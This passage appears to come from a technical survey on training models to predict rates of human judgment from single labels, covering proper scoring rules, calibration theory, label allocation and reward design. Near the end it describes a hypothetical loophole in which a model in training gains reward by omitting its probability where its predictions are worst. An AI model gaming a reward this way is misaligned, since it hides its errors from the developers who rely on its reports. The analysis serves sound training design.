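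Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker assumption that doesn't use scores. It requires only that the answers have some order, possibly unknown, such that a higher-ranked answer beats any third answer at least as often as a lower-ranked one does. Chatterjee (2015) proved in *Matrix estimation by Universal Singular Value Thresholding* that under this assumption, one comparison per pair is enough to recover all the probabilities as the number of answers grows.

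Chatterjee's method writes the results as an n-by-n table of ones and zeros and breaks the table into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value). Random noise alone produces patterns with strengths up to about 2√n, so the method drops every pattern below roughly that level and adds up the rest. Each entry in the resulting table is an estimated probability that also draws on thousands of comparisons between other pairs.

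Chatterjee's bound on the squared error was of order n^(−1/4). Shah and colleagues improved it to n^(−1/2) and showed that this method can't do better. They also found that the best possible error under strong transitivity is between orders 1/n and (log n)²/n, almost as small as for Bradley-Terry scores. For 10,000 answers and constants of 1, Chatterjee's bound is 0.1, the improved bound is 0.01, and the best possible error is between 0.0001 and 0.0085. However, the method known to reach the optimum must search all orderings of the answers, and Shah and colleagues suspect that no fast algorithm can compute it.

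Assuming much less than this brings almost no benefit. Shah and colleagues show that if the ranking only determines which answer wins more than half the time, the worst-case error is nearly as large as with no assumption at all. The higher-ranked answer's probability of winning can then be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 in each pair, and data on other pairs don't help estimate it. *On Estimation in Tournaments and Graphs under Monotonicity Constraints* (2016) points out that recovering the table requires some structural assumption. Without one, the estimate for a pair is its observed share of wins, as *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) notes, and after a single comparison that share is 0 or 1.

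Chatterjee proved that no procedure can reliably tell from the same comparisons whether the recovery error is small, unless it assumes something about the probabilities. Intuitively, as with Barber's list of coin flips, a table of wins and losses could also come from pairs on which everybody agrees.

All these results require each answer to be compared with many others. In LMArena's data, most answers appear in only one comparison, so fitting a separate score for every answer would mean estimating two scores from one vote. Reward models avoid this by computing the score from the text, so all answers share the same parameters. They usually keep the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that a single score per answer explains people's choices. Li and colleagues instead have their judge predict the probability for each pair directly.

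### Pooling similar items

Another way to share information is to pool the labels of similar items before training. Weerasooriya, Liu and Homan (2020), in *Neighborhood-based Pooling for Population-level Label Distribution Learning*, treat an item's five or ten labels as a small sample from a population. They find other items with a similar mix of labels and replace the item's own mix with the average over this neighborhood.

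This can't work with one label per item, because each item is then either 100% yes or 100% no. The method would pool the yeses together and the noes together, so every pool would also have a rate of 100% or 0%. Similarity has to come from the items' features instead.

In *Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data*, Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues (2023) compared both kinds of similarity on six sets of social media posts, each reduced to 2,000 posts. They measured the KL divergence between the predicted and observed label distributions, which is zero for a perfect match. The best pooled model beat one trained on the unpooled label distributions in all six sets. When only text features determined the pools, the divergence fell from 1.092 to 0.450 on one set of tweets and from 1.462 to 0.884 on another. But on the set with the fewest labels, about three per post, the divergence rose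 from 0.889 to 0.991. That set comes closest to having one judgment per post, so the evidence for pooling by features in advance is weak.

The 2020 study shows how pooling can appear to work better than it does. In one setting, the typical neighborhood contained 967 of the 1,000 training items. The divergence fell from 1.088 to 0.021 and accuracy rose to 100%. But the researchers scored the predictions against the pooled labels, which were by then almost the same for every item, so the model only had to learn the overall average.

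### One label on many items, or ten on fewer

A developer who can afford 10,000 labels has to decide whether to spread them over 10,000 items or to collect several per item. For estimating the average rate of a group, the answer follows from a short formula. With K randomly chosen items and m labels on each, the variance of the estimated average is

V/K + J/(Km),

where V is the variance of the true rates across items and J is the average judgment variance. The first term comes from choosing only some of the items and the second from asking only some of the people. More labels per item reduce the second term but not the first.

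Suppose the rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and J = 1/6. One label on each of 10,000 items gives a variance of 0.25/10,000 and a standard error of 0.005. Ten labels on each of 1,000 items give a standard error of 0.010, twice as large for the same number of labels. Matching the first design with ten labels per item would take 4,000 items and 40,000 labels. With only 1,000 items, the standard error would stay above 0.009 no matter how many labels each item had.

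A group average is a model with one parameter, and the same reasoning applies to larger models, with V as the variation in rates that the model's features don't explain. Better features make V smaller, and the smaller V is, the less harm repeating items does. Still, 1,000 items can't determine more than 1,000 parameters, and they include fewer rare kinds of item than 10,000 would.

Repeating items is sometimes better. If the developer cares only about a fixed set of 1,000 items, the first term of the formula disappears, and ten labels on each item give an overall average with a standard error of 0.004. For example, a company may want to know how people rate its 1,000 stock replies, and it may also want a separate rate for each reply.

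Items can also cost more than labels, for example if an expert has to write each item. If a new item costs as much as c labels, the best number of labels per item is √(cJ/V). For uniform rates this is √(2c), or four labels per item when c = 8. In that case, with a budget that would buy 10,000 labels, four labels on each of 833 items give a standard error of 0.0122, compared with 0.0150 for one label on each of 1,111 items and 0.0134 for ten labels on each of 556.

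Measuring how much the rates vary within a group also requires repeated labels, as the pairs of X-ray judgments showed, but these take only a small part of the budget. A developer could put one label on each of 8,000 items and two on each of another 1,000. The standard error of the group average would rise only from 0.0050 to 0.0052, and the 1,000 pairs would be enough for one group under Ahdritz and colleagues' bound. Several people need to judge each item in an audit set for the same reason.

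### 50,000 items with one label against 5,000 with ten

Li and colleagues compared the two allocations for training automated judges. Each item paired a request from an existing collection with two answers from open-source language models. One training set had 50,000 items with one label each, and the other had 5,000 items with ten labels each. They trained Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B and tested them on 1,000 further items with ten labels each.

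The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger language model, rather than from people. It judged each pair in a role chosen at random from seven, such as a safety advocate or a champion of brevity. The everyday user role was four times as likely to be chosen as any other.

On the 5,000 items, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train the judge to state the share of the ten votes that favored answer B, with or without reasoning first. On the 50,000 items, they used reinforcement learning with a reward based on either the Brier score or log loss. Each cell below gives the result for Gemma, then for Qwen.

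| Method | Squared error | Agreement | F1 | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.1255 / 0.1823 | 0.777 / 0.672 | 0.526 / 0.449 | 0.118 / 0.185 | 0.162 / 0.228 |
| Untrained, stated probability after reasoning | 0.1065 / 0.1571 | 0.789 / 0.724 | 0.535 / 0.487 | 0.087 / 0.169 | 0.145 / 0.197 |
| Untrained, answer probability | 0.1162 / 0.1775 | 0.807 / 0.738 | 0.567 / 0.498 | 0.129 / 0.210 | 0.142 / 0.213 |
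| Answer probability with temperature scaling | 0.0839 / 0.1173 | 0.807 / 0.740 | 0.567 / 0.498 | 0.083 / 0.153 | 0.122 / 0.165 |
| 5,000 × 10, fine-tuning | 0.0972 / 0.1143 | 0.831 / 0.826 | 0.562 / 0.559 | 0.097 / 0.134 | 0.126 / 0.139 |
| 5,000 × 10, fine-tuning with reasoning | 0.1033 / 0.1033 | 0.821 / 0.812 | 0.558 / 0.608 | 0.111 / 0.110 | 0.133 / 0.132 |
| 50,000 × 1, Brier reward | 0.0764 / 0.0893 | 0.871 / 0.858 | 0.590 / 0.580 | 0.088 / 0.102 | 0.095 / 0.110 |
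| 50,000 × 1, log reward | 0.0934 / 0.1192 | 0.855 / 0.824 | 0.578 / 0.558 | 0.114 / 0.147 | 0.117 / 0.147 |

The squared error compares the prediction with each verdict's share of the ten votes, while agreement and F1, in the last two columns, use majority labels. The squared error is therefore the better measure of how well the judge recovers the probabilities. Agreement is the fraction of items where the judge picks the majority verdict. F1 accounts for both missed and false verdicts, averaged over A, B and tie.

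With the Brier reward, single labels on 50,000 items clearly did better than ten labels on 5,000. The squared error was 21% lower than that of the better fine-tuned model for Gemma and 14% lower for Qwen. Swapping the order of the two answers also changed these judges' verdicts less often. The Gemma judge kept its verdict in 89% of cases and the Qwen judge in 90%, compared with at most 84% for the fine-tuned judges.

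The log reward did not produce the same advantage. Qwen trained with it had larger squared error and worse calibration than either model fine-tuned on the 5,000 items. In Li and colleagues' results, reinforcement learning on single labels consistently outperformed fine-tuning on vote shares only with the Brier reward, and even then Qwen's F1 was an exception. Their conclusion that it does so consistently is therefore too broad.

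The advantage is also hard to attribute to the allocation, because the training method changed too. A follow-up on Qwen addresses this by using the Brier reward on the 5,000 items with ten labels each. The resulting judge beat the untrained model but still did worse than the one trained on 50,000 items with one label each. This supports the researchers' view that the variety of items matters. But if both models went through their data once, the one with 50,000 items also received ten times as many updates, which could explain part of the difference.

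Temperature scaling was competitive with training for Gemma. It requires no retraining and divides the model's raw scores for A and B by a single number chosen on held-out data. It gave Gemma a calibration error of 0.083, slightly below the best trained judge's 0.088, and a lower squared error than fine-tuning on the 5,000 items. Reinforcement learning with the Brier reward reduced Gemma's squared error by only another 9%, compared with 24% for Qwen, so training was more clearly worthwhile for Qwen.

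Even the best judge's predictions were far from the true rates. Its squared error of 0.0764 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.28, so it might predict 0.5 where the votes split 78 to 22. Noise in the ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of the squared error, so the root-mean-square error against the true rates would still be at least 0.23.

The Brier-reward judges had a smaller advantage when tested against human judgments. On 1,000 items, each labeled by three human experts, they agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time for Gemma and 73.0% for Qwen, compared with 72.5% and 71.9% for the judges fine-tuned with reasoning. These gaps are smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points, and the fine-tuned judges had the higher F1 for both models. All four judges agreed with the majority more often than GPT-4 did (66.5%).

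In another test, the Qwen judges predicted how often people would prefer Gemma 1.0 to its successor, Gemma 1.1, on 900 requests from Chatbot Arena. People preferred the older model in 43.4% of cases, and the closest prediction was 36.6%. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. A plausible explanation is that Gemini's judgments in seven roles differ from those of the site's visitors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning efficiently from a given population's labels than about predicting human preferences.

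### Soft labels and majority votes

An earlier experiment with human labels seems to favor repetition. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2017), in *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference*, trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They supplemented about 550,000 ordinary training items with either 180 items labeled 1,000 times each or 180,000 new items labeled once each, so both additions had the same number of labels. They used the repeated labels as soft labels, which are the shares of people who gave each answer.

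Of the four soft-label versions the researchers tried, only the best one gave higher accuracy than the new items for all three models (77.4% vs. 76.9%, 85.1% vs. 84.8% and 87.9% vs. 87.1%). The average accuracy of the four versions was about equal to the accuracy with new items for one model, lower for another and higher for the third. The new items were also at a disadvantage because they came from a different collection of texts than the test items. The study measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from it which allocation recovers rates better.

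Lalor and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly repeated labels lose their value. When they used labels from 20 randomly chosen people per item instead of 1,000, one model's accuracy averaged 76.9% over ten runs, compared with 76.7% with all the labels.

Adding all 180,000 repeated labels as separate training examples gave the lowest accuracy for two of the three models, probably because just 180 items then made up about a quarter of the training data. Using separate labels instead of soft labels loses no information. With log loss, training on seven yeses and three noes for one item is the same as training on a share of 0.7 with ten times the weight.

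Most other studies of soft labels compare them with majority votes, not with single judgments. Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced the KL divergence from the human distribution by 32% on average, but their reductions for the three datasets were 32% for images, 13% for sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, which average about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and barely changed on the others. The improvement in the predicted distributions is convincing, but it doesn't support their recommendation to collect several labels per item by default. The soft labels and majority votes came from the same human votes on the same items, so the comparison can't show whether the extra votes helped more than extra items would have.

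The harm came from taking the majority. At q = 0.7, training a model on single judgments pushes its prediction toward 0.7. The majority of three judgments is yes 78% of the time, and the majority of 100 is almost always yes, so training on those labels pushes the prediction toward 0.78 or nearly 1. Collecting more judgments therefore makes the target worse if only the majority is kept.

The method of combining votes into a soft label can matter. *Multi-View Knowledge Distillation from Crowd Annotations for Out-of-Domain Generalization* (Wright and Augenstein, 2022) compared several methods on four language tasks, testing each model on data from a different source than its training data. Some methods used the plain vote shares or a smoothed version, while others tried to estimate how reliable each annotator was. No method was consistently best. Smoothed shares worked well on two tasks with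 fewer than 1,000 training items but poorly on detecting toxic comments, where the reliability models did much better. Averaging the different soft labels gave steadier results.

Reliability models assume a correct answer and give less weight to people who often depart from it, so on a question of taste they can bias the rate against minority views, as Cai and Li's filter could. Datasets with one judgment per item avoid the choice between plain shares and reliability estimates. When an item has several judgments, storing each one separately makes it possible to compute both.

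## Choosing the loss function

A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty based on the observed judgment, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. The choice of loss function matters when each example has only one judgment, because some natural-looking penalties train the model to predict the majority answer instead of the share of people who say yes.

### Proper scoring rules

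Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that weather forecasters sometimes reported something other than what they expected because it would score better. Brier proposed squared error as a score that gives them no reason to misreport. The original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the Brier score used here.

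A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005; journal version 2007), Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952 and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. McCarthy (1956) and Savage (1971) worked out the general form of these rules, which Gneiting and Raftery extended to almost any kind of forecast.

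For one item with rate q and prediction p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

and its slope in p is 2(p − q). The expected log loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

with slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)). Both slopes are negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so both losses are smallest at p = q and nowhere else.

Absolute error, |p − y|, does not train a model to predict calibrated probabilities. If q is the probability that y = 1, the expected loss is q + (1 − 2q)p. This is linear in p, so it is always minimized at p = 0 or p = 1. When q = 0.7, for example, the loss is lowest at p = 1 instead of p = 0.7. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) include this as an exercise.

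Accuracy depends only on whether the predicted probability p is on the right side of one half, so it is proper but not strictly proper. If the model answers at random, saying yes with probability p, its expected accuracy is 1 minus its expected absolute error, so training for accuracy also pushes p to 0 or 1. Mey and Loog show that the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, has a similar defect. The output that minimizes the expected hinge loss is the same for every true rate between 0.5 and 1, so no formula can recover the rate from it.

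These are the expected losses when q = 0.7, with natural logarithms and a coin flip at p = 0.5:

| Prediction p | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

### How single labels train towards an unseen rate

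Each entry in the Brier column is 0.21 plus the squared distance between p and 0.7. In general,

E[(p − y)²] = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

This follows from writing p − y as (p − q) + (q − y) and squaring it. The cross term, 2(p − q)(q − y), averages to zero because y averages to q. The average of (q − y)² is the judgment variance, which equals q(1 − q) because y is a yes-or-no draw.

The judgment variance doesn't depend on p, so it doesn't change the value that training moves the prediction toward. Under squared error, a single label y pulls the prediction by 2(y − p), which averages to 2(q − p), where q is the probability of a yes. At p = 0.7, a yes pulls up by 0.6 and a no pulls down by 1.4. If 70% of the labels are yes, each pull weighted by its frequency is 0.42, so the two cancel and the prediction stays at 0.7, even though every label is 0 or 1. At p = 0.5, a yes and a no pull equally hard,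 but there are more yes labels, so the prediction rises.

The loss alone doesn't determine q. An expected Brier score of 0.25 could come from a perfect prediction on an evenly split item, or from a prediction of 0.9 on an item with a rate of 0.7. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. In the units used here, a forecaster who said 0.3 every time would score 0.21, while one who said 0.2 every time would score 0.22. The extra 0.01 is the squared-error term, (0.3 − 0.2)², and the remaining 0.21 is the variance term, which neither forecaster could remove without telling the occasions apart.

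Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) point out in *this-that-model-1.0* that the variance cancels when two models are scored on the same items, so single labels can show which model is closer to the true rates but not how close either one is. They could measure the distance directly because they used a simulated world with known rates. There, a randomly chosen different move sometimes replaces the intended one, and the model has to predict whether the executed move will avoid a collision. For example, if the intended move is safe and happens 80% of the time, and one of the three alternatives is also safe, the true rate is q = 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.87.

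The model, with about two billion parameters, trained on one random outcome per question and never saw the true probability q. Its root-mean-square error was about 0.11, compared with 0.22 for always predicting the average rate. This is direct evidence that a language model can learn rates from single outcomes, at least in a simple setting with clean labels. The model's accuracy was 74.5%, and no predictor could have exceeded 74.6%, so accuracy could barely improve even though the probabilities were still noticeably off.

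Log loss splits in the same way. Its expected value is

[−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))].

The first bracket is the Shannon entropy of the judgment, which no predictor can remove. The second is the KL divergence from the prediction to the true rate. For q = 0.7 the entropy is 0.611. A prediction of 0.5 adds 0.082, and a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.154, even though both are 0.2 away from the true rate.

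### The general form

All smooth, strictly proper scores for yes-or-no outcomes follow one pattern. Take the score as something to maximize, such as the Brier score or log loss with a minus sign. Its slopes in p are

w(p)(1 − p) when y = 1, and −w(p)p when y = 0,

where w is a positive function. The average slope is then q·w(p)(1 − p) − (1 − q)·w(p)p = w(p)(q − p), which always points towards q. Any positive w therefore gives a strictly proper rule.

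The pattern is also necessary. Let a(p) and b(p) be the slopes of the score when the label is 1 and 0. If the expected score peaks at p = q for every true probability q, then q·a(q) + (1 − q)·b(q) = 0, so a(q)/(1 − q) = −b(q)/q, and this ratio is w(q). Absolute error doesn't fit the pattern because its slopes are 1 and −1, so w(p) would have to equal both 1/(1 − p) and 1/p.

For the Brier score, w is 2 everywhere. For log loss, w is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 101 at p = 0.01.

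The function w also has a practical meaning. Suppose somebody acts whenever the predicted rate exceeds a threshold c, with a loss of c for acting on a no and 1 − c for failing to act on a yes. Acting is then worthwhile exactly when q is above c. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) explains that every proper scoring rule is a mixture of such losses over different thresholds, and w(c) is the weight on threshold c. For instance, with w = 2 and y = 0, the weighted losses add up to the integral of 2c from 0 to p, which is p², the Brier score.

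The Brier score gives equal weight to all thresholds, while log loss gives a threshold of 1% about 25 times the weight of a threshold of 50%. A developer who wants to flag any answer that more than 1% of people would find offensive has a reason to prefer log loss. Thresholds near 50% matter more for choosing between two answers that most people find acceptable.

### Log loss or Brier score

The difference between Brier score and log loss is clearest for rare preferences. If 1 person in 100 prefers answer B and the model predicts 1 in 1,000, the excess Brier score is 0.009², or about 0.00008. Predicting 0.509 for an evenly split item gives the same excess. With log loss, the excess is 0.0141 for the first error and 0.00016 for the second, so the tenfold underestimate counts almost 90 times as much.

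A drawback of log loss is that it has no upper limit. A single yes on an item with a prediction of 0 makes it infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012) note in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* that logistic regression has difficulty fitting rates close to 0 or 1, because its raw output must go towards minus or plus infinity as the predicted rate approaches 0 or 1.

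Neither loss corrects for mistaken labels. If raters press the wrong button 2% of the time, an item that nobody prefers gets a yes label 2% of the time, and both losses train a flexible model to predict 0.02. But the losses differ in how much one mistaken label changes a confident prediction, and that difference depends on how the model produces its probability.

Most models compute an unbounded number z, the logit, and set p = σ(z). Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, study such combinations of a proper loss with a function that links raw outputs to probabilities. Since the slope of σ is p(1 − p), the gradients in z are

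p − y for log loss, and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for the Brier score.

The steepness of log loss near 0 and 1 cancels the flatness of the sigmoid there. Nothing cancels it for the Brier score, so the pull of a surprising label almost disappears. When an item receives a yes, the upward pull on z is:

| Prediction before the yes | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
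| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

If the yes in the last row was entered by mistake, the Brier score's weak response is an advantage. If the model is wrong, that weak response makes it learn very slowly. Suppose an item's true rate of yes judgments is 0.7, the model initially predicts 0.01, and each training step moves the logit z by 0.1 times the average gradient. The prediction reaches 0.5 after about 90 steps with log loss and about 860 with the Brier score. Optimizers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, compensate for some of the difference in overall gradient size, but with the Brier score, confident errors still contribute little to each update compared with the other items in the batch.

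Log loss therefore seems the better default for training through a sigmoid, particularly if the model starts out overconfident. The Brier score makes more sense when mistaken labels are common and rates near 0 or 1 don't matter much. Developers can also combine the two, because a sum of proper rules is proper. Cheng and colleagues trained on a weighted average of them, partly to limit the penalty for rare confident errors. This comparison applies to losses that act on z directly. Gradients differ when the score is used as a reward for a probability the model writes out.

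### Where a proper loss can still miss

Properness concerns the expected loss on a single item when the model can choose any p. Training can fail to meet these conditions in three ways.

Minimizing log loss may not give calibrated probabilities if the model can't represent the true rates. According to the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library, its logistic regression gives well-calibrated predictions by default because it minimizes log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with one feature, x. Half the items are noes, with x spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are yeses, with x spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true rate of yeses is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1.

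Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these three steps. The curve with the lowest log loss is approximately σ(1.45x), which predicts 0.79 at x = 0.9, where the true rate is 0.5, and 0.85 at x = 1.2, where the true rate is 1. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated, but the S-curve has a lower loss because it distinguishes the items better. When a model can't match the true rates, the choice of loss also affects which curve it fits. Minimizing log loss gives the smallest average KL divergence from the true rates, while minimizing the Brier score gives the smallest average squared distance.

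Too few labels can also leave p far from q, even with the right kind of model. If 100 similar items each have a 0.01 probability of a yes, there is a 37% chance that none of them gets one. The best fit to those labels is then p = 0 under either loss. Menon and colleagues cite earlier findings that logistic regression's estimates are biased in small samples, and more so when one answer is rare. A large network can also memorize individual labels, which lowers the training loss but worsens predictions for new items.

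Finally, training may stop too early. In the example with a starting prediction of 0.01, after 100 steps the model trained with the Brier score would still predict about 0.012, while the one trained with log loss would predict more than 0.5.

### When minimizing the loss gives calibration

A model can be calibrated without reaching the lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues show that calibration depends on whether the loss could be lowered by adjusting the model's outputs based only on those outputs. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for a group of items and 70% of them turn out yes. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.7 lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. If no such replacement lowers a strictly proper loss, the model is perfectly calibrated.

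Real models are only approximately calibrated, and a neural network can't easily apply arbitrary, jumpy replacements. The researchers therefore allow only gradual adjustments, in which the amount added to a prediction changes by no more than the prediction itself does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in the expected Brier score that any such adjustment achieves. They compare it with the smooth calibration error, which is the largest possible average of (y − p)η(p), where η is any equally gradual function with values between −1 and 1. Their theorem is

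(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error).

In the example with 0.9, the smooth calibration error is 0.2 and the gap is 0.04, exactly the lower limit. A model comes close to the upper limit if it predicts 0.49 for items that are all yes and 0.51 for an equal number that are all no. Its smooth calibration error is only 0.0051, because moving every prediction by 0.01, to 0.5, would make it perfectly calibrated. Its gap is 0.0101, almost twice as large. A similar theorem holds for log loss, with adjustments to the logit instead of the probability.

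The theorem explains why logistic regression can fail. Its logit has to be a weighted sum of the features, so it can't represent a nonlinear adjustment of its own output. A decision tree can represent any adjustment by changing the values at its leaves, and a deep network can approximate one with an extra layer or two, so a well-trained network has probably already made any improvement this simple. Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this for training that minimizes the Brier score plus λ times a measure of the model's complexity. If the allowed models include all adjusted versions of themselves, and an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity, then the gap is at most λ, because otherwise the adjusted model would have had a lower total. With λ = 0.01, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.1.

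That proof assumes unlimited data, and its connection to ordinary network training is a conjecture. The conjecture fits one historical pattern. Image classifiers that memorized small datasets were often badly calibrated, while recent models trained on huge datasets are better calibrated, presumably because their training loss is close to their loss on new data.

The theorem also covers calibration but not recovery of each example's true probability. A model that predicts 0.7 for both the blunders and the differences in tone has no post-processing gap, because no function of the prediction can separate them.

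Later work analyzes finite samples instead of unlimited data. In *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, Fujisawa and Futami (2025) bound the error for training with a standard penalty on large parameter values. Their bound adds up the effects of the penalty, incomplete optimization, the model's complexity and the sample size. For one simple model with a single input, a penalty of 0.01, perfect optimization and the other constants set to 1, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.41 with 10,000 labels and 0.13 with a million, at 95% confidence. These are loose limits, not typical errors. They also prove that the condition about adjusted versions fails for closely related models with several inputs, for which their bound shrinks more slowly.

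Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, cover boosted trees and two-layer neural networks. They show that the smooth calibration error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a term that grows with the model's complexity. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends the link between calibration and post-processing to any number of classes, which covers judgments with more than two possible answers, such as A, B or tie.

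Predictions with a small smooth calibration error can still lead to bad decisions when someone acts on a threshold. In the example with 0.49 and 0.51, a person who acts whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5 would be wrong every time. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, 2025) shows that post-processing can limit these errors for forecasts made one after another. If the predictions are within a distance ε of being calibrated, the remaining decision error is of order √ε, so a distance of 0.01 could still leave a decision error of around 0.1.

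## Training with rewards instead of a loss

To minimize a loss, a developer has to calculate how a small change in each model parameter would change it. This is easy when the prediction is an answer probability taken directly from the model's output distribution. It doesn't work when a language model reasons in free text and then writes "0.7". The model draws each word at random, so the written number jumps between values instead of changing smoothly with the parameters.

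Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each finished output. REINFORCE, the basic method, samples an output and moves the parameters in the direction

(reward − baseline) × ∇ log P(output),

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters. Outputs that earn more than the baseline become more likely, and outputs that earn less become less likely. A common baseline is the average reward of several outputs for the same item. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular method for training language models, uses this baseline.

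Rewards are also common where a system sees only the result of its own choice. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a design paper from the software company Softplan, gives the example of an office that sends a court communication to one of its units. The office learns whether it chose the right unit, but if it chose wrongly, it doesn't learn which unit was right. The paper recommends reinforcement learning for such data. If the developer knows the label and can read the model's probabilities, it recommends a loss, which has the same optimum without sampling noise.

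Yes-or-no judgments don't create this problem, because if "yes" was wrong, "no" was right. Even with more options, a loss can work. In *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model to sort bank customers' messages, with ten options per message. For each of 5,000 messages, the data recorded one chosen option and whether it was right. The loss was the squared difference between the model's probability for that option and 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong. The trained model was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 94.6% for training on full labels and 90.5% for training only on the choices that had been right. Yuan simulated the feedback from known labels, so real feedback may be messier, but the result suggests that free-form reasoning is the stronger of the two reasons to use rewards.

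### Probabilities written out as text

If the model writes its prediction p as text, the reward can be a proper score of that number. Li and colleagues use 1 − (p − y)², so rewards range from 0 to 1. For an item with rate q, the expected reward for writing p is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

Suppose q = 0.7 and the model writes 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in four sampled outputs. If the judgment is yes, the rewards are 0.84, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99, so training makes 0.9 more likely. If the judgment is no, they are 0.64, 0.51, 0.36 and 0.19, so training makes 0.6 more likely. Neither judgment gives 0.7 the highest reward, but averaged over 70% yeses and 30% noes, the rewards are 0.78, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.75, and 0.7 has the highest. The model therefore has to train on many similar items before the updates settle on the right number.

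The best policy also writes the same number every time. If the model writes 0.5 half the time and 0.9 the other half, its average of 0.7 is correct, but its expected reward is 0.75 instead of 0.79. In general, the expected reward falls by the variance of the written numbers plus the squared error of their average. The model's randomness is therefore not part of its forecast, whereas it would be if we measured the forecast by counting how often the model answered yes. Li and colleagues prove that the best policy always states q, provided the model can write the right number for every item.

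Their alternative reward is log loss with the sign reversed. They first clip p to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the lowest possible reward is ln 0.001, or about −6.9. A model that writes 1 for an item with q = 0.7 has an expected reward of −2.07, compared with −0.61 for writing 0.7. However, all predictions below 0.001 get the same reward, so if one person in 10,000 would say yes, the model has no reason to write 0.0001 instead of 0 or 0.001. For rates between 0.001 and 0.999, the best prediction is still q.

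Even after clipping, the log reward has a range of almost 7, compared with 1 for the Brier reward, so a few surprising judgments can dominate an update. This may be one reason Li and colleagues' judges did worse with the log reward.

With a sigmoid output, the Brier score gives confident predictions small gradients, which slows training. Rewarding the model for the number it writes avoids this problem. When q = 0.7, the average reward is 0.31 for writing 0.01 and 0.75 for writing 0.5, which is a large difference. But training can use that difference only if the model sometimes writes something other than 0.01. If all the sampled outputs for an item contain the same number, their rewards all equal the baseline, and the update is zero.

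### Output without a readable number

Sometimes the output contains no usable number, for example because the model left out a required tag. The developer has to choose a reward for these outputs, and if it is too high, training can favor them.

Li and colleagues give unreadable output the lowest reward that a readable prediction can get, so writing a number is never worse than writing none. This is 0 for the Brier reward (a Brier loss of 1) and ln 0.001 for the log reward. They report that this default drove the share of readable outputs toward 100%.

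Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, chose a milder default, counting a missing or malformed probability as 0.5, for a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever the outcome. The agents in this study carry out tasks such as shopping on a simulated website, and at each step they state the probability that the attempt will succeed. Each attempt's single outcome is the label for all its steps.

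If used alone, this default would let a model lower its expected loss by not writing a readable number. A perfect predictor would gain nothing by doing this, because its expected loss of q(1 − q) is never above 0.25. But if a model still in training writes 0.9 where q is 0.6, its expected loss is 0.24 + 0.3² = 0.33, so it would do better by writing nothing readable. Training would then teach the model to leave out the number on the items where its predictions most need correcting.

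Hathidara adds a separate bonus of 0.2 for a readable number, which closes most of this loophole. If the Brier term has full weight, writing a number gives a higher expected reward than not writing one whenever its expected loss is below 0.45. Only extreme errors exceed that, such as writing 1 for an evenly split item, which has an expected loss of 0.5. In one test with these weights, readable outputs rose from 8% before training to 100%.

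The default reward for unreadable output also has to fit the reward formula. If the reward is −(p − y)², a default of 0 gives unreadable output the highest possible reward, so the default should be −1.

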